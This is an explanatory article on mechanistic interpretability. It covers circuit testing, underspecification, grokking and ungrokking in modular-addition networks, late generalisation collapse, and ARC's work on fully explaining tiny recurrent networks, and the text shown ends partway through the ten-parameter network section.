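# Reverse-engineering small neural networks to explain their behaviour and predict when a learned property would break

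## What reverse-engineering a network means, and how it could predict failure

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. These start out random, and training changes them little by little until the calculation gives the right answers on a large set of examples. The people who train the network choose the form of the calculation and the examples, but training determines the method the finished network uses to get from a question to an answer, and they usually don't know what that method is. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work it out from the finished network, as an engineer might take apart a machine that came without drawings.

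A network's mechanism is the sequence of internal steps by which it turns an input into an output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes studying it as ordinary reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. The paper defines understanding a network as knowing enough about its mechanism to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach another practical goal such as controlling it. By that standard, a good account of how a network gets answers right ought to show where it will get them wrong. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compares knowing where a network will fail to knowing the tolerances of a well-understood instrument. A prediction from mechanism is a claim about where a behaviour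 will fail, based on how the network works rather than on seeing it fail.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces reverse-engineering back to work in the 1990s that redescribed small networks as finite-state machines, which are sets of states with rules for moving between them. The programme took its present form when *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined individual neurons in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. A neuron is one hidden unit, whose output is a single number. Olah and colleagues argued that networks contain features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, and that the weights between features form methods people can read. Some neurons, for example, respond to curves at one particular angle. The weights that reach such a neuron from simpler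 curve detectors are positive along the line of the curve, and negative where the simpler detector prefers the opposite angle. When the researchers set new weights by hand to follow this pattern, the copy behaved much like the original. Networks are not always this easy to interpret, because they also store more features than they have neurons by letting features share neurons (superposition). Olah and colleagues stressed that such claims can be refuted, because someone who understands part of a network should be able to predict what changes when its weights change.

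*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) applied the approach to the transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. The researchers began with transformers of one or two layers, at a time when the language model GPT-3 had 96. Even with a single layer, the full effect of one component on the next word was a table of about 2.5 billion entries, which they could search but not hold in their heads. Still smaller networks are appealing because a researcher can write down every parameter, try every possible input and train hundreds of copies to see which findings recur. Whether the findings also hold for large models is a separate question.

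### How a small transformer computes an answer

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and scores every possible next token.

1. The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers, its embedding. A small model may use 64 numbers per token, a large one tens of thousands. Information about the token's position goes in as well.
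2. This list starts a running sum, one for each position in the text. Researchers call it the residual stream. Every later component takes its input from the running sums and adds its output back to them.
3. Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a score for that position and every earlier one, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and adds a correspondingly weighted mixture of information from those places to the running sum. Where a head takes information from and what it copies are separate matters, governed by separate parameters.
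4. MLP neurons (the letters stand for multi-layer perceptron) work on one position at a time. Each neuron computes a weighted total of the numbers in the running sum. In the simplest design it outputs that total if it is positive and 0 if it is not. It then adds a fixed pattern of numbers, scaled by its output, to the running sum.
5. After the last layer, the model converts the running sum at the final position into one score per possible token. These scores are the logits. A standard formula turns them into probabilities: with only two candidates, logits of 2 and 0 become about 88% and 12%.

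Steps 3 and 4 make up one layer, and a model repeats them as many times as it has layers. Because each component only adds to the sum, the end state has a simple form:

final running sum = embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

Apart from some rescaling, the logits are a weighted total of the numbers in that sum. A researcher can therefore estimate how much each head or neuron contributed directly to a given answer, which is a large part of why transformers are well suited to reverse-engineering.

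Recurrent networks process a sequence one item at a time and carry forward a single fixed-size state. Convolutional image networks apply the same small pattern detectors at every position in the image.

### Circuits, and how to test them

A circuit is the part of a network, with its connections, that carries out one behaviour. An invented network, far smaller than any transformer, shows how researchers test a proposed one. Its task is to give the larger of two numbers, x and y, and all its training examples use numbers from 0 to 10. It has three neurons. Write pos(z) for "z if z is positive, otherwise 0":

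- A = pos(x − y)
- B = pos(y)
- C = pos(−x)
- answer = A + B + C

For the pair (7, 3), the neurons give A = 4, B = 3 and C = 0, and the answer is 7, which is correct.

Ablation means removing or overwriting a component to see what the network can no longer do. Setting A to 0 changes the answer for (7, 3) to 3, and setting B to 0 changes it to 4. Setting C to 0 doesn't change the answer for (7, 3) or any training pair. The proposed circuit is therefore A and B, where B supplies the second number and A adds any amount by which the first number exceeds it.

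Ablation shows that A matters, but not what information it carries. Patching can test this by copying an internal value from one run of the network into another. On the pair (8, 2), A equals 6. Copying that 6 into the run on (7, 3) changes the answer to 6 + 3 = 9, which is in neither pair but is what the proposed explanation predicts.

The result depends heavily on the choice of inputs. On the pair (3, 7), A is already 0, so a researcher who tested only pairs like that would conclude that A does nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn more generally in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching identifies only the components that respond to the difference between the two chosen inputs, and that the result does not extend beyond the kind of input tested. They also prefer replacing values with those from another real input rather than with zeros, because a zero has no special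 meaning inside a network and may push it into a state it never normally reaches.

The direction of copying matters too. Copying a value from a run with the wrong answer into a run with the right one tests whether a component is necessary, while the reverse tests whether it is enough to restore the behaviour. Restoring one of two components has no effect if the behaviour needs both, and knocking one out has no effect if either is enough. The second situation is common in real transformers, where "backup" heads often take over when a researcher ablates the main one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

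Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the network computes, as tested by interventions of this kind. Explanations are rarely completely faithful. According to Barez and colleagues, a published circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour. They also recommend ablating random sets of components the same size as the circuit for comparison.

The invented circuit passes all its tests, and its mechanism can be used to predict a failure. B outputs 0 for every negative number, so the network should fail when y is negative. For (4, −3), the circuit gives A = 7 and B = 0, for a total of 7. The right answer is 4, and the whole network does output 7. But the same circuit also makes a false prediction. For (−2, 1), it gives 0 + 1 = 1, which would be correct, but the network outputs 3 because C, which output 0 throughout training, now adds 2. Ablating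 C had shown its effect only on the inputs tested. Reading the formulas for all three neurons would have revealed the mistake, but doing the same for three million neurons would be very hard.

### Why a good test score does not settle the matter

Suppose a second network computes pos(x − y) + y, with y passing straight through. The two networks agree on every pair of numbers from 0 to 10, and both score 100%. The usual test uses held-back examples from the same source as the training data (the training distribution), so it cannot tell the two networks apart. However, only the second network is also right on negative numbers.

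D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, named this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified when it could return many networks that do equally well on held-back data and provides no basis for choosing among them. They found signs of it in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. In these areas, even changing the random seed, which fixes the random choices in training, altered how a network behaved on tests outside its training distribution.

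Networks that score almost the same on a standard test can still differ in the kind of *generalisation* (giving right answers on inputs that were not in the training data) that a user might care about. The clearest demonstration is in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, where McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the last component and the order of the examples. They all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, but their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2% on sentences with subject and object swapped, where, for example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not mean that the lawyer visited the doctor.

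The difference was already present in the weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes one group of copies that used syntax and another that treated a sentence more or less as a bag of words. It also reports an earlier finding that the two groups occupy separate basins, which are regions of low error separated by weight settings with higher error. This is encouraging for finding such differences by inspection, though telling the two groups apart falls far short of explaining how either works.

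### Three ways a learned property breaks

The swapped sentences are an example of a break on new inputs, in which the network receives an input outside its training distribution and a method that used to give right answers no longer does. This can happen without anyone intending it. To predict it, a researcher has to find the condition the mechanism relies on, such as "y is never negative", and work out when real inputs will violate it.

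Other inputs come from an attacker who wants the network to fail. Anyone who knows about neuron B can enter (4, −1000) and get 1004. With image classifiers, the attacker typically makes changes too small for a person to notice. For some networks, researchers can prove that no change below a given size will alter the answer on a particular image, but the proof covers only that image. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compared how networks trained from different seeds fared on two separate test sets. For handwritten digits, the seeds that did well on the first set also did well on the second, with correlations of at least 96.6%. For a data set called Mars Frost, the correlation was as low as 31.1%. An attacker's inputs are also the hardest test of an explanation, because the attacker can look for whatever the explanation left out, such as neuron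 C.

Further training can break a property even without unusual inputs. Suppose the developers of the invented network continue training it only on pairs in which y is the larger number, with weight decay, a penalty that pushes parameters towards zero. Neuron A now outputs 0 on every example, so the data no longer affects its weights and the penalty shrinks them. The network stays accurate on the new training pairs but loses the ability to answer (7, 3). Barez and colleagues note that, in practice, when developers update a model after release, their earlier evaluations describe a version that is no longer running, and a mechanism can change without any change in the measured scores. Predicting this kind of break requires knowing which components will be inactive on the new training data.

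### The questions to put to each case

It matters whether researchers predicted a failure before they saw it. Explaining a known failure is much easier, because one can keep looking inside the network until something fits. An early finding by Elhage and colleagues is closer to a prediction. In a one-layer model, an attention head determines where to copy from and what to add in two separate steps, so it cannot treat every combination of three words independently. If it makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. This follows from the design alone, and the researchers found many such errors when they read through the weights. They did not measure how much the errors hurt the model's performance.

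A prediction of failure is more useful when it is specific. One trial could refute "The network will output 7 for (4, −3)", because it gives both the input and the wrong answer. "The network will do badly on unusual inputs" is of little use because it is nearly always true.

A count of which predictions came true has to include the misses, like the one on (−2, 1). Barez and colleagues complain that papers often leave out negative results and failure cases. A correct prediction does not prove the explanation either. Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers and found internal patterns that helped forecast which rule a model would apply to unfamiliar inputs, even where ablation showed that the pattern worked against that rule. An explanation's faithfulness and its predictive success therefore need separate tests.

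The last question, which enthusiasts most often skip, is whether a simpler test that doesn't examine the network's internals would have found the same failure. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which run a network on inputs designed to probe one requirement at a time, such as pairs of inputs that differ in a single respect. The swapped-subject sentences were a test of this kind, and they exposed the weakness in BERT without any analysis of its internals. In the invented network, trying one negative number would have revealed the failure as well as the whole analysis did. Reverse-engineering a network is slow, so it is worth doing mainly when it identifies inputs that nobody would have thought to try, or predicts damage from further training before it happens.

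## Modular addition: how generalisation forms and when further training undoes it

Modular addition, a very simple task, is the best-known case in which researchers predicted damage from further training before seeing it. The sums wrap around like hours on a clock, so on a 12-hour clock 10 + 3 gives 1. The main experiments use a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so 50 + 80 gives 130 − 113 = 17. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, few enough to test a network on every one.

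A small network learning this task can get nearly all its training examples right while its accuracy on held-back examples stays near chance. Much later, sometimes after hundreds of thousands of training steps, the held-back accuracy suddenly rises to near-perfect. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) recounts that Power and colleagues documented this delayed jump, which researchers call grokking, in 2022. It is surprising because a network that gets all its training examples right by memorising them has no obvious reason to change.

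Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 and worked out how it did so. The network has four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It takes three tokens as input (the two numbers and an equals sign), and its answer comes from the logits at the equals sign. The researchers trained it on 30% of the possible pairs, about 3,800, with weight decay. It soon got all of these right, but needed around 10,000 passes through the training data to learn the rest.

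### Adding numbers as angles

The trained network represents each number as a point on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. Let w = 2πk/113, where the whole number k is the frequency.

1. The embedding replaces the number a with cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. Raising a by 1 moves the point k/113 of a turn. The same happens to b.
2. The attention heads and MLP neurons combine these coordinates into those of the point for a + b, in line with two identities from school trigonometry:
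   - cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   - sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. The output weights contain cos(wc) and sin(wc) for every possible answer c. Multiplying and adding once more gives cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others.
4. The network does this at several frequencies at once and adds up the results:

logit for c ≈ sum over k of (weight of k) × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

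The wrap-around needs no separate calculation, because 113 steps bring a point back to where it started, so 130 and 17 land on the same point.

Step 2 requires multiplication, which is hard for a network that mostly adds. But an attention head can multiply, because it scales the information it copies by an attention weight, and both the information and the weight depend on the input. Two of the four heads do this, each at a single frequency, while the other two only strengthen the embeddings. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a formula made of such products at one frequency.

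The trained network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One would not be enough, as 50 + 80 at frequency 14 shows. The number 50 sits at 70.1° and 80 at 328.1°. They add up to 398.2°, which is equivalent to 38.2°, the position of the right answer, 17. But 25 sits at 35.0°, only 3.2° away, because adding 8 at this frequency moves the point almost exactly once round the circle. The wrong answer 25 therefore scores cos(3.2°) = 0.9985, only 0.0015 less than the right one. Any other single frequency would have the same problem. Since 113 is prime, the frequency only changes the order of the 113 numbers around the circle, and they are always evenly spaced, so the nearest wrong answers are always about 3.2° from the right one.

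It is a different wrong answer at each frequency, though, so adding frequencies together separates them:

| Frequency | Right answer | Wrong by 8 | Wrong by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

If all five frequencies count equally, the wrong answer with the highest logit is off by 16, and the gap between its logit and the right answer's is 2.41, compared with 0.0015 for one frequency. A network could also widen this gap by scaling up its logits. To make the right answer ten times as likely as the closest wrong one, a one-frequency network would have to multiply its logits by about 1,500, while the five-frequency sum needs no scaling. Large logits require large weights, which weight decay penalises.

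Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation using the loss, the quantity that training reduces, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, averaged over examples. Guessing at random among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73, and the trained network's loss on held-back pairs was 0.00000024. The five-cosine formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits, and replacing the real logits with the formula cut the loss by about 80%. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything except those five lowered it by 70%. When they blocked the ten directions in the neurons' output that carry the five cosines and five sines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing.

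### Watching the circuit form

Once they knew what the finished circuit looked like, Nanda and colleagues looked for it in copies of the network saved earlier in training, using two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in the logits, so it measures how well the circuit would do by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those five frequencies are removed, which measures how well the network can do without the circuit.

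For roughly the first 1,400 passes through the data, excluded loss fell together with the ordinary training loss, as the network memorised examples without using the key frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was now using the circuit even for examples it had already memorised, but its loss on held-back pairs hardly moved, because the memorised material was still adding noise to the logits. The held-back loss dropped suddenly only between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as weight decay removed the memorised material. The apparently sudden jump in accuracy was the end of a gradual process that had lasted thousands of passes.

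This is a strong demonstration that a test score can miss a change in mechanism, but it isn't quite a forecast. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. The frequencies also differ from run to run. Networks of the same design trained from four other random seeds each ended up with three or four frequencies. For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues got around this by computing excluded loss for each of the 56 possible frequencies and taking the highest, which gave much the same result. Still, they write that they had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

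### Clocks, pizzas and cosets

Other researchers soon found that networks can solve the same task in different ways. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59. A standard one-layer transformer added angles, a method they called the clock. They then fixed the attention weights so that the heads could no longer multiply. This network also placed its numbers on circles, but used a method they called the pizza. According to *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), the clock multiplies the embeddings of the two numbers, while the pizza adds them.

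An ordinary clock face shows how adding can work. The point halfway between 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4, and so does the point halfway between 2 and 6. Halfway between 9 and 11 lies the direction of 10, exactly opposite 4. All these pairs add up to 8 on the clock, and all their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can work out the answer from where the midpoint falls, as if the face were a pizza cut into slices. In formulas:

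- clock: logit for c = cos(w(a + b − c))
- pizza: logit for c = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza algorithm is the distance from the centre to the midpoint of the two numbers, so the signal vanishes when the numbers are opposite each other. On a clock face, the pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but for the pairs closest to opposite the signal shrinks to about 3% of its full strength.

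Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only one circle in the embeddings and removing the others. The pizza network's accuracy was 32.8% overall and dropped to zero at particular differences between a and b, while the clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. With three circles, the pizza network reached 91.4% and the clock network 100%. After this kind of removal, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the pizza network's logits, and the clock formula for about 75%.

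The prediction correctly identified which pairs would fail. But the researchers had already noticed that the network's confidence depended on a − b before they proposed the pizza algorithm, and the complete failures appeared only after they had removed most of the circles. In the intact network, the circles compensate for one another, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Zhong and colleagues also found extra circles on which the near-opposite pairs of a main circle become neighbours. These extra circles contributed little to the finished network's answers, and the researchers suspect that they were useful early in training and that weight decay then shrank them.

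The researchers also found that networks could switch abruptly from one method to the other as width or attention strength varied. Some networks used several imperfect versions of the pizza method at once, and others did not arrange the numbers in circles at all. An explanation of one modular-addition network therefore may not apply to another.

A similar dispute concerns group operations, a broader family of tasks. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two into a third. The numbers 0 to 112 with modular addition form a group, and so do the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that networks learn group operations through representations, which assign a matrix to each element so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of their combination. For modular addition the matrices are rotations,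 and the method reduces to the cosines above. In a network trained on the 120 rearrangements, two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the logits, and using only that part of the logits lowered the loss on held-back data by 70%. Every network they examined fitted this description, but the choice and number of representations, and the order in which the network learned them, varied with the random seed.

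Stander and colleagues, also in 2023, examined networks trained on the same kind of task but explained them differently, using cosets. On a 12-hour clock, the hours 0, 3, 6 and 9 form a small group, and shifting them all by 1 gives the coset 1, 4, 7 and 10. In their account, the neurons detect which coset an element belongs to, and several such memberships together determine the answer. Having two such different accounts of the same kind of network is uncomfortable for the field, because both teams had intervened on their networks to check. Researchers have applied a stricter test to an even smaller network by turning an explanation into a proof of the network's accuracy.

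*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) tries to unify these accounts. A prime number of hours has no exact cosets of this kind, but the paper reports that neurons behave as if approximate ones existed. In one of the pizza networks from Zhong and colleagues, neurons with frequency 15 that respond strongly to a number a also respond strongly to a + 4 and a − 4, since 59/15 is nearly 4. These neurons give roughly the remainder after division by 4, and neurons at other frequencies give other remainders. By the Chinese remainder theorem, enough remainders identify a number. The paper finds the same pattern in a clock network, and concludes that clocks and pizzas are versions of one approximate method.

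This may well be the right description of what the networks have in common. However, it is less useful for predicting failure, because it leaves out that opposite pairs weaken the pizza algorithm but not the clock algorithm.

### Why a generalising circuit wins

To explain why a network would abandon a memorised solution that works, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that two circuits develop side by side. One memorises the training examples and the other generalises, here by using trigonometry to add. The network's logits are the sum of the two circuits' contributions.

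Once every training answer is right, the network can still lower its loss by giving those answers with more confidence, which means larger logits and usually larger parameters. Weight decay pushes the other way. The total that training minimises is

prediction loss + (strength of weight decay) × ½P²

where P is the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared parameters. Training settles where the two pressures balance. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from a small parameter norm. Suppose that one circuit needs a norm of 10 to produce certain logits and another needs 20. The second costs four times as much in weight decay for the same benefit, so training gradually shifts the network towards the first.

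On this account, grokking needs three conditions: the network has both a generalising circuit and a memorising one, the generalising circuit is more efficient, and it is slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked that these conditions are enough with a simulation in which both circuits were fixed tables and training could only adjust how strongly each one counted. The simulation produced grokking when all three conditions held. The loss on held-back data never fell when they made the generalising table less efficient, and it fell immediately when they made both tables equally quick to learn.

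The theory makes predictions once it includes the amount of training data. When a new pair joins the training set, a circuit that performs the addition already gives the right answer and needs no change, but a circuit that memorises must also store the new pair, so it needs a larger norm to produce the same logits. The memorising circuit should therefore become less efficient as the dataset grows, while the generalising circuit's efficiency should stay the same. With only a handful of examples, memorising should be more efficient, so there should be a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient.

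It follows that a network that has generalised should lose that ability if it continues training on a set smaller than the critical size, because memorising then incurs the smaller penalty. Varma and colleagues called this ungrokking. Generalisation should drop abruptly as the size of the set falls below the critical size. Removing examples should be enough to cause ungrokking, whereas catastrophic forgetting, the more familiar way in which networks lose abilities, typically involves training on something new. The strength of weight decay should not change the critical size, because it scales the penalty on both circuits equally. Close to the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture of the two circuits and generalise only partly, which Varma and colleagues called semi-grokking.

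### Testing the predictions

To measure efficiency, Varma and colleagues trained networks with only one of the circuits. They produced pure memorisers by training on random answers, which leave nothing to generalise. For pure generalisers, they trained on large sets and checked that over 95% of the size of the logits came from trigonometric terms. As the data grew, memorisers needed a larger norm to produce the same logits and generalisers didn't, as predicted. Results varied considerably between random seeds, and some memorisers were more efficient than the generalisers.

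To test for ungrokking, the researchers trained networks on all 12,769 pairs, then continued training on a small subset and measured accuracy on the pairs they had left out. When the subset was small enough, this accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero, while accuracy on the subset itself remained perfect. The change was sharp, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay were almost identical. One set of experiments used seven subset sizes between 390 and 1,494 pairs, with ten seeds each, and final accuracy on the left-out pairs was around 70% with 800 to 1,000 pairs. The researchers repeated the test on nine other tasks, including other kinds of modular arithmetic and permutations. Many of these networks also stopped generalising, and for most tasks weight decay again made no difference to the subset size at which this happened.

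Semi-grokking was harder to find. The theory allows for it but doesn't require it, since training near the threshold might also settle on one circuit or the other. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from scratch, ten at each of 20 training-set sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six ended with partial generalisation, and one example levelled off at 83% test accuracy. Others plateaued only temporarily, including a network trained on 1,532 pairs that reached about 55% after 8 million passes, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100%.

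Ungrokking does well by the standards for a prediction from mechanism. The researchers described a failure that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported, and predicted what would cause it, how sharp it would be and what would not affect it. Someone could have found the same failure without the theory, by retraining a network on less data and measuring its accuracy. But the theory gave the researchers a reason to try this, and it also led to the less obvious prediction about weight decay.

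It did not supply the critical size, which Varma and colleagues had to find by experiment. The threshold depended on a network's history. One network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 pairs to reach 70%, more than twice as many as networks that had generalised first. They concluded that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting point affects which circuits training finds. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) reports that the threshold also varies with network size, with larger models needing fewer training examples to generalise.

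The prediction also relied on little of the detailed reverse-engineering. It required knowing only that there were two circuits and how the weight norm each needs depends on the data. Varma and colleagues used the trigonometric mechanism to confirm that a generalising circuit existed and to measure its strength, but the argument for a threshold would be the same for a clock, a pizza or any other method that works on new pairs. They say outright that they do not understand how the memorising circuit works.

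Experiments in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) independently support the link with dataset size. Networks trained on too little modular addition data memorised it and never generalised. At the critical dataset size, networks took about 3,500 steps to reach 100% on held-back pairs. With more data, they took only about 500 steps, generalising almost as soon as they had memorised the training set. This agrees with Nanda and colleagues, who found no delay with enough data.

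*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, which used addition modulo 97, found that networks generalised only within a narrow range of weight decay. This does not necessarily contradict Varma and colleagues, whose claim is about where a network ends up once training has settled. With very weak decay, a network may take too long to get there, and very strong decay may prevent it from learning either circuit. But the setting still matters for getting a network to generalise in a reasonable time.

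### Other explanations of grokking

Researchers have proposed many other explanations, some easier to reconcile with circuit efficiency than others. One early suggestion was that training moves randomly among solutions that fit the data until it finds one that generalises. Nanda and colleagues' measurements count against this, because the circuit grew steadily. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) reports another idea, that grokking was specific to transformers, but researchers soon found it in other kinds of network.

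Thilak and colleagues attributed grokking to "slingshots", sudden spikes in the loss during training. Varma and colleagues replied that most of their networks grokked without any. Liu and colleagues argued in 2022 that a network generalises once it has enough data to determine the right internal arrangement of the numbers. Varma and colleagues objected that this would not explain partial generalisation. In 2023 Liu and colleagues showed that changing the size of a network's initial parameters can produce or prevent grokking, even on tasks unrelated to arithmetic. This fits with circuit efficiency if large initial parameters merely make the generalising circuit emerge more slowly.

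*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) describes the process without mentioning competing circuits. Once a network has memorised its training data, many parameter settings fit the data perfectly, and training moves through them towards the one with the smallest norm. The two accounts overlap a great deal, since an efficient circuit is one that allows a small norm. But the norm account can't predict ungrokking without the circuit account, which identifies the method that needs the smaller norm on a given dataset.

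The most serious problem for Varma and colleagues' explanation is that some networks grok without weight decay, although the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition grokked only with some form of regularisation (a pressure towards simpler solutions). Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete. They suspect that ordinary training already has a weaker preference for efficient circuits, which weight decay adds to. They also do not explain why the generalising circuit is slower to learn, or why the time to grok grows so steeply as the training set shrinks.

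### Collapse after very long training

Without weight decay, generalisation can also break down when the data stays the same. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits from just 1,000 images for 10 million steps, far longer than usual. Its accuracy on the training images remained perfect, but its accuracy on new images peaked after about a million steps and then dropped to around 50%. This is a severe loss, though still well above the 10% that guessing would give. Prakash and Martin call this collapse anti-grokking. The theory of Varma and colleagues doesn't predict it, because the training set stayed the same size and there was no weight decay. When Prakash and Martin added a little weight decay, accuracy slipped slightly and then held steady.

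They looked for warning signs in the weights, without identifying any circuit or using any test data. The weights of a layer form a grid of numbers, and they computed each grid's eigenvalues, which show how strongly the weights line up in shared patterns. In a trained layer, a few eigenvalues are usually much larger than the rest. The first warning sign is α, which describes how quickly these large eigenvalues become rarer as their size increases. According to the theory behind the method, an α of 2 is ideal and anything lower indicates overfitting. In the digit network, the average α was 4.0 when the network had only memorised, 2.9 near its peak and 1.1 after the collapse.

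Shuffling all the weights in a layer reveals the second sign. This destroys any pattern, so the eigenvalues should look like those of a random grid. If one is still far too large, Prakash and Martin call it a correlation trap. It can arise when a few weights have grown very large. After the collapse, the first layer had 7.5 traps on average. Its strongest pattern had been a vague ring when the network was at its best, but now looked like the digit 8. Prakash and Martin take this to mean that the network had begun to memorise typical training images.

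The theory did predict that traps would harm generalisation, and none of the other measures tested clearly identified the collapse. But timing matters most for a warning, and the evidence on timing is mixed. The 2025 paper describes α as an early indication. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, keep that description but also report that α fell below 2 just after accuracy had dropped, which would make it a confirmation rather than a warning. They now treat traps as the main sign and report that traps appear right at the onset of the collapse. The two papers disagree about whether traps were already present at peak accuracy, just before the onset. The earlier paper reports one trap in each of the two layers it examined, while the later paper reports none.

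The 2026 paper also found a late collapse in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, again together with many traps. This time α rose instead of falling, reaching about 3.1 in one layer, so a falling α can't serve as a general warning of collapse. Traps alone can't either, because the digit network with weight decay also developed a few and lost very little accuracy. Reading such statistics takes much less work than finding a circuit, and it detected a failure that the circuit theory had missed, but it doesn't show which answers will go wrong. Prakash and Martin found unusually many layers with α below 2 in two of OpenAI's open-weight language models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and could conclude only that this might hurt the models "in unpredictable ways".

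## Finding the second-largest number: how complete an explanation of a tiny network can be

The formula for the modular-addition network leaves 5% of the variation in its logits unexplained, and researchers have no agreed way to decide when an explanation is complete. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, has proposed a standard and tried it on very small networks. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a set of recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands one with 32 parameters, but says it doesn't understand one with 432, despite working hard on it.

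The networks ARC has studied longest are recurrent networks that output the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For 0.3, 1.9, −0.4, 1.2, the answer is the fourth position. ARC measures accuracy on random numbers drawn from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred on 0 with about 95% of values between −2 and 2.

### Explaining a network by estimating its accuracy

ARC's standard for explaining why a network does well is to estimate its accuracy from its weights, not from a sample of inputs. ARC calls this a mechanistic estimate. Some of these estimates are very crude. For example, someone who hasn't looked at the weights could estimate that a network choosing among ten positions is right 10% of the time. ARC therefore scores estimates in two ways.

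One way to score a mechanistic estimate of a network's accuracy is to compare its error with that of ordinary sampling for the same amount of computation. Running the 432-parameter network on 10,000 random sequences would typically give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, and making that error ten times smaller would take a hundred times as many sequences. Since a single estimate could be right by luck, ARC averages the error over many versions of a network, either from different random seeds or with noise added to the weights.

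The other score, surprise accounting, measures how much an explanation relies on coincidence. It is counted in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a coin flip landing a particular way. A coincidence with a 1 in 2,048 chance counts as 11 bits, because it is as unlikely as 11 coin flips all landing heads. The total includes every fact about the weights that the researchers had to check, plus any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy once they have the estimate. ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select it. Training has to arrange some coincidences among the weights for the network to work, but if an explanation needs far more than training arranged, the researchers have probably missed a simpler reason.

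### The ten-parameter network

The smallest network that ARC describes in detail reads just two numbers, x and then y, so finding the second-largest means finding the smaller. It has two neurons, U and V. ARC first rescales them so that their input weights are 1 and −1, which doesn't change any answer. As before, pos(z) means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. After the network reads x:

- U = pos(x)
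- V = pos(−x)

After it reads y:

- new U = pos(y − pU + qV)
- new V = pos(−y + rU − sV)

In the trained network, p and s are between 0 and 1, while q and r are at least 1. The network then computes a logit for each position. Only the difference D between them matters (second position minus first):

D = b × (new V) − a × (new U)

Here a and b are positive, and each combines two output weights. The network answers correctly if D is positive when y is smaller and negative when x is smaller.

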